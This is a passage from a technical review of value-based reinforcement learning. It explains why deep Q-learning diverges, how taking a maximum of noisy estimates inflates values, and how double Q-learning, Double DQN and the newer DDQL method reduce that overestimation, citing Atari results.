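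Other proofs rely on limits on the estimates or the agent's behavior. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a linear form of Q-learning that uses a target network and truncates estimates that are too large. It is stable up to the error that the linear function makes unavoidable. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, did without a target network. They built on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn, who proved that the weights stay bounded if the agent chooses actions with a particular randomized rule. The rule favors actions with higher estimates, and how strongly it favors them depends on the size of the weights. The proof requires little random exploration and a strong preference for high estimates, so the data come from a nearly greedy policy. Bounded weights can still be far from correct, and Liu and colleagues did not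 prove that the weights settle on a single solution.

Another remedy is to follow the full gradient of a suitable error measure instead of the semi-gradient. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several such methods that converge off-policy with linear functions. According to Fellows and colleagues, practitioners rarely use these methods because they need a second set of weights with its own learning rate, which is hard to tune.

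None of these guarantees applies to DQN as Mnih and colleagues trained it, with a large network, a maximum in the target, experience replay and abrupt changes in the greedy action.

### How far one update spreads

For neural networks, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, approximated what a single small update does to all the action values at once. If Q is the list of values for every pair of state and action, then

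Q_new ≈ Q + αKD(T − Q)

where T is the list of Bellman targets computed from Q. The table D records how often each pair appears in the training data, and K records how much an update for one pair moves the value of another. The three parts of the triad each have a place in the formula: function approximation in K, off-policy data in D and bootstrapping in T. In tabular Q-learning an update moves only its own entry, so all the entries of K that link different pairs are zero. In the two-state example, an update for A moves B's value twice as much as A's own.

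Achiam and colleagues asked when this update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of values closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeating a contraction always leads to a single solution, here the optimal values. If K stays constant, as it does for linear functions, the update is a contraction when the steps are not too large and every pair *i* satisfies

(1 + γ) · Σ |Kᵢⱼ|ρⱼ ≤ (1 − γ) · Kᵢᵢρᵢ

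Here ρ is the frequency of a pair in the data, and the sum runs over all other pairs *j*. To meet the condition with γ = 0.99, the total spillover from all other pairs must be at most 1/199 of the pair's own effect. In the two-state example with equal updates, the spillover onto A is about 400 times the limit. Achiam and colleagues called the condition "extremely restrictive". It is sufficient but not necessary for stable learning. The analysis leaves out target networks, and in a neural network K changes after every update.

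The formula shows how errors can reinforce each other. If the data lack some action, the network sets its value only by generalizing from other actions. If that value rises slightly, bootstrapping passes the increase on to earlier states, and generalization from those states raises the missing action's value again. Achiam and colleagues expected this to be most likely at the start of training, when the agent has little data.

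They also measured K in newly initialized networks for controlling simulated robots. Spillover increased with the number of layers and was often highest in networks that, like DQN's, set negative results to zero. These measurements suggest which designs are riskier but do not predict how often a given agent will diverge. K is known as the neural tangent kernel, and *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) points out that the theory of it usually rests on assumptions that do not fit reinforcement learning.

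### How often Atari agents diverged

In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often Q-learning becomes unstable by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They tested 336 combinations of settings and ran each one three times per game, for a total of 57,456 runs. The settings differed in the kind of target, the number of rewards in the target, the size of the network and the way of sampling from the replay memory. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of DQN's training in 2015.

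Van Hasselt and his co-workers tracked the largest absolute Q-value in each run and called anything above 100, the largest value possible with clipped rewards, soft divergence. This limit is lenient. DQN's average values on two games in 2015 stayed below about 11, so a run with estimates of 60 could be badly wrong and still count as stable.

Any Q-learning target has to choose an action in the next state and then supply its value. The online network or the target network can do either job, which gives four kinds of target:

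| Target | Chooses the action | Supplies the value | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Online network | Online network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target network | Online network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning (as in DQN) | Target network | Target network | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning (as in Double DQN) | Online network | Target network | About 10% |

Inverse double Q-learning, like plain Q-learning, bootstraps from the network being trained, so it lacks the stability of a frozen target. But it chooses the action with one network and values it with another, which reduces maximization bias, the upward error that comes from using the same noisy estimates for both steps. The drop from 61% to 33% therefore suggests that this bias contributes to divergence. Taking the value from the target network lowered the divergence rate further.

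No run diverged so far that it produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. The percentages average over many combinations, some deliberately extreme, so they are not the failure rates of a typical DQN and are more useful for comparing settings.

### Longer returns, prioritized replay and bigger networks

The number of rewards in the target mattered most. A multi-step return adds up several real rewards before it bootstraps:

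r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ · max Q(sₙ, a)

where *n* is the number of steps and sₙ is the state the agent reaches after them. With one step and γ = 0.99, the estimate at the end has a weight of 0.99, and with ten steps it has a weight of 0.90. Plain Q-learning showed soft divergence in 94% of runs with one step and in 21% with ten. The overall rate of 61% implies about two-thirds for three steps, the only other length in the study. The other targets followed the same trend.

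Later theory also supports longer returns. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that off-policy learning with linear functions converges once *n* is large enough, though the required *n* can be very large. In the two-state example, the *n*-step target for A is γⁿ · 2*w*, which stays above *w* until *n* reaches 69. Ten steps helped the Atari agents far more than this example would suggest. The drawbacks of longer returns are that the targets are noisier and the stored rewards come from the actions of an older policy.

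Prioritized replay made divergence more common. It draws each stored transition in proportion to its most recent error raised to some power, rather than drawing all transitions equally often, so the agent trains more on what it predicted badly. With a power of 1, a transition with an error of 1 is drawn ten times as often as one with an error of 0.1, and with a power of 2 it is drawn a hundred times as often. This pushes the training data further from what the agent's own policy would produce. As prioritization became stronger, soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% of runs for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Some runs used a correction that shrinks the updates for transitions drawn too often. Leaving it out raised the share of diverging runs by up to 10%.

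With Q-learning, the divergence rate rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones. This surprised van Hasselt and his co-workers, who had expected larger networks to diverge less because a sufficiently flexible network could store the value of each state separately, like a table. The networks differed in width, not depth, and Achiam and colleagues had found no clear link between width and spillover, so the spillover measurements do not explain the increase. With double Q-learning, the rate was about 10% at every size. Larger networks still played better.

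### Values that pass a million and recover

In many runs the largest Q-value quickly rose above a million and later fell back below 100. The two-state example cannot behave like this, because its single weight grows by the same proportion at every update. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the recovery by adding one learnable number, *u*, so that the value of A is w(1 + u) and the value of B is w(2 + u). With *u* fixed at 0, this is the original example, which diverges. If the agent also learns *u*, the values first grow and then shrink to zero.

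The growth itself causes the recovery. A change in *u* affects the values in proportion to *w*, so the updates to *u* become much larger as *w* grows. As *u* rises, the ratio of B's value to A's falls towards 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, B leads to itself forever and the agent updates both states equally often. When *u* reaches 48, the ratio has fallen from 2 to 50/49. The updates for B then outweigh those for A, and *w* begins to shrink.

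Something similar may happen in a deep network, whose many weights could change how strongly it links one state to another. The growing replay memory may also help, since it covers few situations early in training. But van Hasselt and his co-workers offered the small example as a parallel and did not trace the recovery inside the Atari networks.

Even though the values later recovered, settings that produced values above 100 tended to have low scores. On Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, high values also coincided with low scores early in training. Some Q-learning settings, however, had values around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the estimates were too high by similar amounts and the best action still ranked first. These are only correlations, and one-step targets and heavy prioritization might lower scores for other reasons, so the study does not show how much divergence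 itself lowered scores.

The best-scoring setting combined the plain Q-learning target, which diverged most often overall, with ten-step returns, uniform replay and the second-largest network. It averaged 26 points on Breakout, where DQN had reached 401 in 2015 after training ten times as long. The study therefore describes early learning better than it describes fully trained agents.

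## Why does taking a maximum inflate value estimates?

Divergence is the extreme case, but DQN's predictions were also too high in games where training looked stable. A main cause is that the Q-learning target takes the maximum of noisy estimates for the next actions, and the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. The resulting upward bias is called maximization bias.

### Choosing the highest of several estimates

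Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average. The higher of the two is −1 only if both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 1, so its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

The same holds for any number of actions. If each estimate Q(a) equals the true value Q∗(a) on average, then

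E[ max Q(a) ] ≥ max Q∗(a)

where E is the average over the random errors. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for the truly best action, and that estimate is right on average. The two sides are equal only if no other action ever gets a higher estimate than the best one.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tested this by adding zero-mean random noise to the Q-values in the target. Q-learning's values settled above the optimal ones. The noise had little effect on a Sarsa-style update, because that update averages over the policy's actions and positive and negative errors cancel.

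In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same effect outside machine learning, in decision analysis, where people rank options such as investment projects by estimated value and pick the highest. Even if each estimate is right on average, the option they pick will on average be worth less than its estimate. If ten options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the average shortfall is 1.54 times the standard deviation of the errors. With two options, it is 0.56 times the standard deviation.

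The bias also depends on how the errors are correlated. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduce Smith and Winkler's version of the two-option example. If both estimates are always too high or too low together, the bias disappears, because the higher estimate is then equally likely to be 1 or −1. If they always err in opposite directions, the higher estimate is always 1 and the bias doubles. The outputs of a Q-network share every layer except the last, so some of their errors are probably common to all actions and add nothing to this bias.

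The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average disappointment falls from 0.85 when the options tie to 0.54 when they are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original paper had printed 0.22 for a spacing of 1, which is about how far the highest estimate lies above the true value of the best option rather than the chosen one. The remaining 0.32 arises because the decision maker picks one of the worse options 27% of the time.

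For Q-learning, 0.22 corresponds to a target's error relative to the optimal value, and 0.54 to its error relative to the value of the action the agent would actually take. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation in the second way, as a Q-value above what the agent's current greedy policy obtains. The comparison of DQN's predictions with its actual returns in the 49 games also measured overestimation this way.

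### How far the bias can build up

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the effect in Q-learning. They assumed that the error in each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε, independently for each action. If all *m* actions in the next state have the same true value, the target is too high on average by

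γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The errors can be treated as *m* points dropped at random on a line from −ε to ε, one for each action. They divide the line into *m* + 1 gaps with an average length of 2ε/(*m* + 1). The highest point is one gap below the top, so its average position is ε − 2ε/(*m* + 1), which equals ε(*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1). If the actions' true values are equal, the bias in the target is γ times this average. If the true values differ, the bias is smaller, and it is zero if the best action's value exceeds the others by more than 2ε.

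With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bias is 0.99 × 9/11, or about 0.81 per update. Bootstrapping then adds to it. The next target contains an estimate that is already 0.81 too high, and the maximum adds another 0.82, so the new bias is 0.99 × (0.81 + 0.82), or about 1.61. If every state adds the same error, the bias *b* stops growing when

b = 0.99 × (b + 0.82)

which gives a value of about 81. Clipped rewards allow true values of at most 100, so a state with a true value of 10 would have an estimate of 91.

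This is an idealized upper limit, which assumes that all ten actions tie in every state, that the game never ends, and that the errors never shrink. The average Q-values that Mnih and colleagues plotted in 2015 stayed below about 11, so the bias in those two games was far smaller. The bias is proportional to ε, so errors a tenth as large would give 8.1 instead of 81. Longer returns also reduce it. With ten real rewards before each bootstrap, the same calculation gives about 7.7, because the bias is multiplied by a discount of 0.90 instead of 0.99 each time. This agrees with the much lower rate of soft divergence that van Hasselt and colleagues found with ten-step returns in 2018. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested using more real rewards in the target.

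### A minimum for errors of any kind

The formula of Thrun and Schwartz requires a particular distribution of errors. In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower limit that applies whatever the cause of the errors, even if they depend on one another. Suppose all *m* actions in a state have the same true value V∗, and the errors are not all zero but add up to exactly zero. Then

max Q(s, a) ≥ V∗ + √( C / (m − 1) )

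Here C is the mean squared error over the actions. If three estimates have errors of 1, 1 and −2, then C is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. By the theorem, the highest estimate must be at least √(2/2) = 1 above the true value, and in this case it is exactly 1 above.

The proof asks how large C can be if the largest error is M:

1. The errors add up to zero, so at least one is negative and at most m − 1 are positive.
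2. The positive errors add up to at most (m − 1)M, and their squares to at most (m − 1)M².
3. The negative errors must add up to the same total in size. Their squares are largest if a single action carries the whole amount, which gives at most (m − 1)²M².
4. All the squares together are therefore at most m(m − 1)M². By definition they equal mC, so C ≤ (m − 1)M², and M is at least √(C/(m − 1)).

The minimum shrinks as the number of actions grows, which seems to contradict the earlier results. With ten actions and C = 1, the lowest possible bias is 0.33. It requires nine estimates that are each 0.33 too high and one that is 3 too low. More actions allow the overestimates to spread more thinly, but random errors rarely fall into such a pattern. Each additional action is normally another chance of a large positive error, so the typical bias grows:

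| Equally good actions | Minimum, C = 1 | Average, normal errors with standard deviation 1 | Average, uniform errors from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.54 | 0.82 |

With two actions, the minimum is higher than both averages because the theorem requires the errors to cancel exactly, so one estimate is always 1 too high. Random errors don't have to cancel, so both can be negative.

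For normal errors, the average bias with *m* actions is at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations and gets close to this limit when *m* is very large. *QSIM* (2026) applies this to teams of agents, where every combination of moves counts as one joint action. Five agents with ten moves each have 100,000 joint actions, so the limit is 4.8 standard deviations. Atari games have at most 18 actions, for which the average bias is about 1.8 standard deviations.

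### Where the errors come from

The maximum turns errors into bias, but it does not create them. They have several sources:

- **Random rewards and transitions.** These affect even a table. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, proved a lower limit on the bias when the agent has tried each of several equally good actions N times. The limit is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards and to 1/√N, so four times as much data only halves it. With ten actions, a standard deviation of 1 and 100 tries of each action, the bias is at least 0.10.
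- **Limited networks.** A network may be unable to represent all the true values at once. Even a network that can represent them makes errors when it generalizes, and Thrun and Schwartz concentrated on this case.
- **Limited data.** The agent has to guess the values of states and actions that it has rarely or never tried.
- **Moving targets.** The policy and the target network keep changing, so the estimates lag behind the values they should match.
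- **Training in small batches.** An update computed from 32 transitions also shifts the values of other states in unpredictable ways. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, argue that more data and larger networks cannot remove this error. It may help explain why DQN overestimates so much in Atari games, which involve little randomness.

Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrated the effect of limited data and limited flexibility with an example that has no randomness. The state is a number between −6 and 6, and there are ten actions. All ten actions have the same true value in any given state. As the state varies, this value follows either a sine wave or a single bump centered on zero.

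"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" fitted a polynomial for each of ten actions to the exact true values at the whole-number states, leaving out two neighboring states each time. The missing pair differed from action to action, so the ten curves disagreed, mostly in and around the gaps. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value.

A polynomial of degree 6 was not flexible enough to match all the points it was fitted to. A polynomial of degree 9 matched them, but it was further from the true values between them, and the overestimation grew. A more powerful model can therefore make the bias worse when data are scarce. This may partly explain why larger networks showed soft divergence more often with plain Q-learning in a 2018 study, although that study did not test the explanation.

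### When inflated values change behavior

Inflated values do not always lead to worse play. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its values.

An equal error in all Q-values would not change the agent's choices, but the maximum tends to inflate some values more than others. Thrun and Schwartz expected the largest bias in tasks like navigation, where many moves lead to almost equally good places, and little bias in games with only a few good moves. By the same reasoning, within a single task, a state with many similar actions ends up with a more inflated value than a state with one clear choice. Bootstrapping then passes the extra error back to every action that leads to the more inflated state, making those actions look better than they are.

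Döring and colleagues analyzed a small task of this type. The agent first goes left or right, then picks one of several actions with random rewards, and the game ends. The average reward is above zero on the left and below zero on the right. Suppose the left side has a single action that always pays 0.1, and the right side has ten actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. After 25 tries of each action, the estimates on the right have a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten averages −0.1 + 1.54 × 0.2, or about 0.21, so the agent usually prefers the wrong side. The average highest estimate on the right falls below 0.1 only after about 60 tries of each action.

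The bias can also reverse the order of values along a path. Thrun and Schwartz considered a task in which the only reward is 1 for entering a goal. The action that enters the goal has a value of 1 and no bias, because the task ends there and the action's target contains no maximum. With γ = 0.95, the action before it should have a value of 0.95 and the one before that about 0.90. If the maximum adds an error of *c* = 0.1 each time, these values become 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 and 0.95 × 1.145 = 1.088. Actions then look better the further they are from the goal, so the agent has no reason to approach it. This happens whenever γ is above 1/(1 + *c*), which is about 0.91 here.

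Even when an agent has learned the rest of the path correctly, a single inflated update can reverse the order of its action values. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning should fail if ε is above 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward.

Thrun and Schwartz then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, using discount factors from 0.1 to 0.98. Their best method worked for lower values but failed completely at 0.98. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1. These failures fit the theory, but a high discount factor also makes divergence more likely, and the experiment did not separate the two causes. The theory also assumes independent errors, but they acknowledged that function approximation errors generally depend on one another.

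Overestimates may also last longer than underestimates. The maximum often passes over an estimate that is too low, but it selects one that is too high and carries the error into the estimates for earlier states. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate guarantees for the two kinds of error in tabular Q-learning, and the guaranteed rate of decay can be slower for overestimates. These guarantees bound the worst case, so an individual run need not show the difference. In a standard textbook example of maximization bias, averaged over ten runs, overestimates did last longer.

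Inflated estimates can therefore mislead an agent about which states are worth reaching. Cini, D'Eramo and colleagues warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) that inflation can make an agent overvalue arbitrarily bad actions.

### The difference from optimistic exploration

Some exploration methods raise value estimates on purpose. Following the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, the agent adds a bonus to the values of actions or states it has little data on. The bonus makes the agent more likely to try them and shrinks as it gathers data. If an action turns out to be bad, the agent has wasted only a few tries on it.

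Maximization bias enters when the agent updates an estimate, so it inflates the values of actions the agent has tried many times as well as those it knows little about. Nothing marks the values of the familiar actions as uncertain, and Van Hasselt and colleagues call this "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

Trying overrated actions again corrects the bias only slowly. In the left-or-right task, an agent that goes right and gets a poor reward lowers its estimate for only one of the ten actions there. The maximum then moves to another overrated action, so going right still looks attractive. The agent has to lower all the inflated estimates before it stops preferring right. The bias sometimes helps by accident, because an overrated action can lead the agent to try something useful that it would otherwise have ignored.

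## How does double Q-learning reduce overestimation, and by how much?

Maximization bias arises because Q-learning uses the same noisy estimates to choose an action and to evaluate it. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed using separate sets of estimates for these two steps, each learned from different data. He designed the method for values stored in a table, and in 2016 he and two colleagues adapted it to DQN with a small change to the target. The resulting agent, Double DQN, predicted its returns far more accurately than DQN and played better on average, but it still overestimated them in nearly every Atari game.

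### The double estimator

Suppose three actions are all worth 0, and the agent has two sets of estimates for them, A and B:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Set B | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The maximum of A is 1.0, which is 1.0 too high. The double estimator also uses A to choose action 1, but takes that action's value from B, which is −0.2. Swapping the roles means using B to choose action 2, and its value in A is 0.4. Individual estimates can still be too high or too low, but an action that A overestimates by chance is no more likely than any other to be overestimated by B, so the errors cancel on average.

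The comparison puts the maximum at a slight disadvantage because it was taken over estimates from only half of the data. If both sets come from equal amounts of data, pooling them gives estimates of 0.4, 0.45 and −0.25, with a maximum of 0.45.

Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate is never too high on average, provided that both sets of estimates are right on average and independent of each other. Whichever action is selected using A, B's estimate of its value is right on average. The expected double estimate is therefore an average of the actions' true values, weighted by how often each action is selected, so it cannot exceed the highest true value.

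The double estimate can, however, be lower than the true maximum. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and A misses the better one 20% of the time. The expected estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, while the true maximum is 1. The estimate is unbiased only if A always chooses one of the best actions. This is certain when all actions are worth the same, which is also when the ordinary maximum is most biased.

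When the true values differ, the double estimator can have the larger bias. The figures below are for two actions with independent, normally distributed errors. The pooled estimates have a standard deviation of 1, so estimates from half the data have a standard deviation of about 1.41.

| Gap between the true values | Average error of the maximum | Average error of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|
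| 0 | +0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.31 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.32 |
| 4 | below +0.01 | −0.09 |

Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proved that such cases exist. He treated the double estimator as a form of cross-validation, which chooses a model on one part of the data and tests it on another. In one example, a classifier had a true error rate of 50% whatever its settings. Taking the lowest error measured across the settings gave an estimate of 41.7%, and cross-validation gave 54.2%.

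No estimator is right on average in every case, even for two normally distributed options. A sensible estimate changes smoothly as the data change, but the true maximum has a kink where a different option becomes the best, and that point can't be located exactly from the data. When the data are divided, using most of them to choose an option and few to estimate its value lowers the bias but makes the result noisier, and the opposite division does the reverse.

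### Q-learning with two tables

Double Q-learning keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B. After each step, the agent tosses a coin to decide which table to update. If the coin selects Q_A, the update is

a∗ = the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a)

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q_B(s′, a∗) − Q_A(s, a) ]

If it selects Q_B, the two tables swap roles. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 and lands in the state with the three worthless actions from the example above. With γ = 0.9, the correct target is 1. Q-learning with table A alone would use 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9, and double Q-learning would use 1 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = 0.82.

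Each table learns from only half of the experience, but the agent can use both when it acts. Van Hasselt argued that the method therefore needs no more data than Q-learning. In his experiments, the agent chose actions using the average of the two values.

Van Hasselt also proved that both tables converge to the optimal action values with probability 1. The conditions are close to those of Watkins and Dayan, except that both tables must receive infinitely many updates and the rewards must have finite variance.

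In the proof, each update of Q_A is an ordinary Q-learning update plus an extra term, γ · [Q_B(s′, a∗) − Q_A(s′, a∗)]. Ordinary Q-learning is known to converge, so it is enough to show that the two tables come to agree, which makes the extra term vanish. The coin toss does not depend on what happened in the step, so on average each update pulls the gap between the tables toward a value no larger than γ times the largest current gap. With enough updates, the gap shrinks to zero.

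### Roulette and a small grid

Van Hasselt's first experiment used roulette. The player can place any of 170 bets of $1 or walk away, which pays $0. Almost every bet has an expected loss of 5.3 cents, so the best choice is to walk away. Each trial updated the values of all 171 actions once, with γ = 0.95.

After 100,000 trials, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 when the step size was 1/n, where n is the number of updates so far. With steps that shrink more slowly, 1/n^0.8, the values were between $9.58 and $9.64. An agent that acted on either set of values would never stop betting. All the bets were inflated by nearly the same amount, not just a few lucky ones, because every bet leads back to the same state and so the same inflated maximum enters every target. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster, without noticeable underestimation.

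Roulette suits double Q-learning unusually well because it has many noisy actions of nearly equal value. The second experiment, on a small grid, is a fairer test. The agent must get from one corner to the opposite one. Each action before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, averaging −1, and the final action at the goal gives +5. The best route takes five actions and earns an average of 0.2 per action.

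Averaged over 10,000 runs, double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning. But after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the best action's value in the starting state was hardly closer to the correct 0.36 than Q-learning's. A policy can be better without accurate values if the values rank the actions correctly. In preliminary tests on the same grid, Q-learning did even worse with higher discount factors, while double Q-learning was almost unaffected.

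### From double Q-learning to Double DQN

A direct translation to deep learning would train two networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to change DQN as little as possible, so in 2016 they used the target network, which DQN already has, as the second set of estimates. The DQN target can be split into a choice and a valuation, where argmax stands for the action with the highest value:

DQN: y = r + γ · Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, a; θ⁻); θ⁻)

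Double DQN: y = r + γ · Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, a; θ); θ⁻)

Double DQN differs from DQN only in that the online network, with weights θ, chooses the action. The target network, with weights θ⁻, still values it. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the target network values moving left at 4.6 and moving right at 5. DQN uses the 5, so its target is 5.95. If the online network rates moving left higher, Double DQN uses the 4.6, and its target is 5.55. If both networks rate the same action highest, the two targets are identical. With the same weights, the Double DQN target can never be higher than the DQN target, because DQN always uses the target network's highest value.

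Van Hasselt and his colleagues first tried the idea on the polynomial example of the previous section, where the maximum of ten curves fitted to different points was almost always too high. They used these curves to choose the best action in each state and took its value from a curve fitted to another set of points. This brought the average error much closer to zero.

Double DQN's two networks are less separate than those two sets of points, because the target network is an old copy of the online network and shares most of its errors. Just after each copy, the networks are identical and Double DQN computes the same targets as plain Q-learning. They then drift apart for 10,000 steps, or 2,500 updates, until the next copy. If the online network has overrated an action for longer than that, the target network overrates it too. A longer interval gives the networks more time to differ, but it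 also makes the targets more out of date.

The similarity between the current and target networks matters most when the agent changes slowly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, tested the Double DQN target in agents that control simulated robots. These agents have a separate policy network that changes gradually, and the target network stayed so close to the current one that overestimation barely fell. Training two value networks, each using the other for its targets, worked better but still left some overestimation. They noted that even these networks are not independent, because they learn from the same replay memory and from each other. Their remedy, clipped double Q-learning, uses the smaller of the two estimates.

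### Predictions and scores on Atari

To isolate the effect of the target, van Hasselt and colleagues kept DQN's network and all its settings. They trained on each game for 200 million frames, about a week on one GPU.

DQN and Double DQN were each trained six times on each of six games, and their predictions were compared with the returns the trained agents collected. DQN's predictions ended far above its returns, while Double DQN's ended much closer to its own. Double DQN also often earned higher returns than DQN.

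In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores began to fall when its value estimates began to rise sharply. Double DQN's training was much more stable on both games.

Van Hasselt and his co-workers used two tests to score agents on all 49 games. The standard test, from 2015, lasted five minutes. The harder test began each game from one of 100 positions that a human expert had reached, and lasted up to 30 minutes. Only points scored after the starting position counted. An agent that had memorized a good sequence of moves from the opening would do badly on this test.

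They also tuned Double DQN for the harder test. The tuned version copied the target network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000, made fewer random moves in training and testing, and used one shared bias weight for all the outputs. These are the human-normalized scores:

| Game | DQN, standard | Double DQN, standard | DQN, human starts | Double DQN, human starts | Tuned Double DQN, human starts |
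|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 233% | 617% | 136% | 654% | 643% |
| Asterix | 70% | 180% | −1% | 69% | 226% |
| Wizard of Wor | 67% | 111% | −15% | −17% | 144% |
| Zaxxon | 54% | 111% | 4% | 93% | 102% |
| Breakout | 1,327% | 1,240% | 1,149% | 1,282% | 1,397% |
| Atlantis | 452% | 321% | 478% | 1,884% | 2,335% |
| Centipede | 63% | 21% | 22% | 39% | 23% |
| Venture | 32% | 8% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
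| Median of 49 games | 93.5% | 114.7% | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Mean of 49 games | 241.1% | 330.3% | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The median better represents the typical game, because Video Pinball alone raises the tuned mean from about 335% to 475.2%. The agent's normalized score on that game was 7,221%, and the human scored less than random play.

When games began from human positions, DQN's median score fell by half, and it scored less than random play on Asterix and Wizard of Wor. Double DQN's median fell by only about a quarter. But its score on Wizard of Wor fell from 111% in the standard test to −17% from human positions, and only the tuned version performed adequately on both games.

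In the standard test, Double DQN scored higher than DQN on 30 games and lower on 18, and both scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. On Centipede it scored 4,139 points, about half of DQN's 8,309. From human starts, though, it beat DQN on Centipede and was far ahead on Atlantis, where it had trailed well behind in the standard test. These reversals suggest that many differences on single games depend on the test or on chance. The DQN scores also came from earlier publications rather than from runs made alongside Double DQN. The gain in the median, which appeared in both tests, is stronger evidence of improvement.

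The scores may understate one benefit, because they again come from the best network saved during training and so largely hide any late collapse.

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) later combined the Double DQN target with five other extensions of DQN, including prioritized replay and three-step returns. The resulting agent matched DQN's best median score after 7 million frames. However, we can infer little from this result about the effect of double Q-learning alone. Rainbow predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns between −10 and 10, so its value estimates cannot exceed 10 however it is trained.

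### Did overestimation cause the collapses?

Van Hasselt and colleagues argued in 2016 that the collapses on Asterix and Wizard of Wor came from Q-learning's "overoptimism" rather than from the general instability of off-policy learning with function approximation, which they resemble. Training became much more stable when they changed only the choice of action in the target. The general instability can cause divergence even without a maximum in the target, as the two-state example showed.

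The experiment supports part of this claim. Double DQN still bootstraps, learns off-policy and uses the same network as DQN, so the deadly triad alone cannot explain why only DQN collapsed. The maximum in DQN's target must have contributed. But with the same weights, the Double DQN target is never higher than the DQN target, so it dampens any self-reinforcing growth in the values, including growth that begins when an update for one state raises the values of others. We therefore cannot tell from Double DQN's stability what started the growth or whether the bias could have caused it alone.

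In 2018, van Hasselt led a different team in a study of soft divergence that compared both factors. They found that separating the choice of action from the estimate of its value made impossibly high values less common, and that also taking the estimate from the frozen copy made them rarer still.

Heavier prioritized replay made unrealistic values more common even with the Double DQN target, so off-policy data still mattered. The 2018 study concluded that the instability of the triad interacts with the overestimation bias from taking a maximum, which is better supported than the 2016 explanation. But its runs were only a tenth as long as those from 2016, and it counted unrealistic values rather than collapses in score, so it does not settle what happened on Asterix.

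*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) states that Double DQN and its successors mainly correct the target, and that researchers have explored other influences on value learning less.

### Training two Q-functions

For a decade, most deep versions of double Q-learning relied on a target network or changed the original 2010 method in other ways. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado returned to the original design. Their method, DDQL, trains two Q-functions, each of which learns from the other's value estimates.

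The two Q-functions are two sets of outputs on one network, so they share every layer except the last. Each has its own target weights. The target for the first Q-function is

y₁ = r + γ · Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, a; θ₁⁻); θ₂⁻)

and the target for the second swaps θ₁⁻ and θ₂⁻. Both the choice and the valuation use frozen weights, so the targets stay fixed between copies. In Double DQN, the choice can change after every update.

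DDQL trains its two Q-functions on different random batches from the same replay memory, and the agent acts on the average of their values. Both start with identical weights, because different starting weights sometimes made training worse. DDQL updates both Q-functions every eight steps, whereas Double DQN updates its single one every four, so DDQL's replay ratio (gradient updates per environment step) is half as high. DDQL takes about 11% longer to train than Double DQN.

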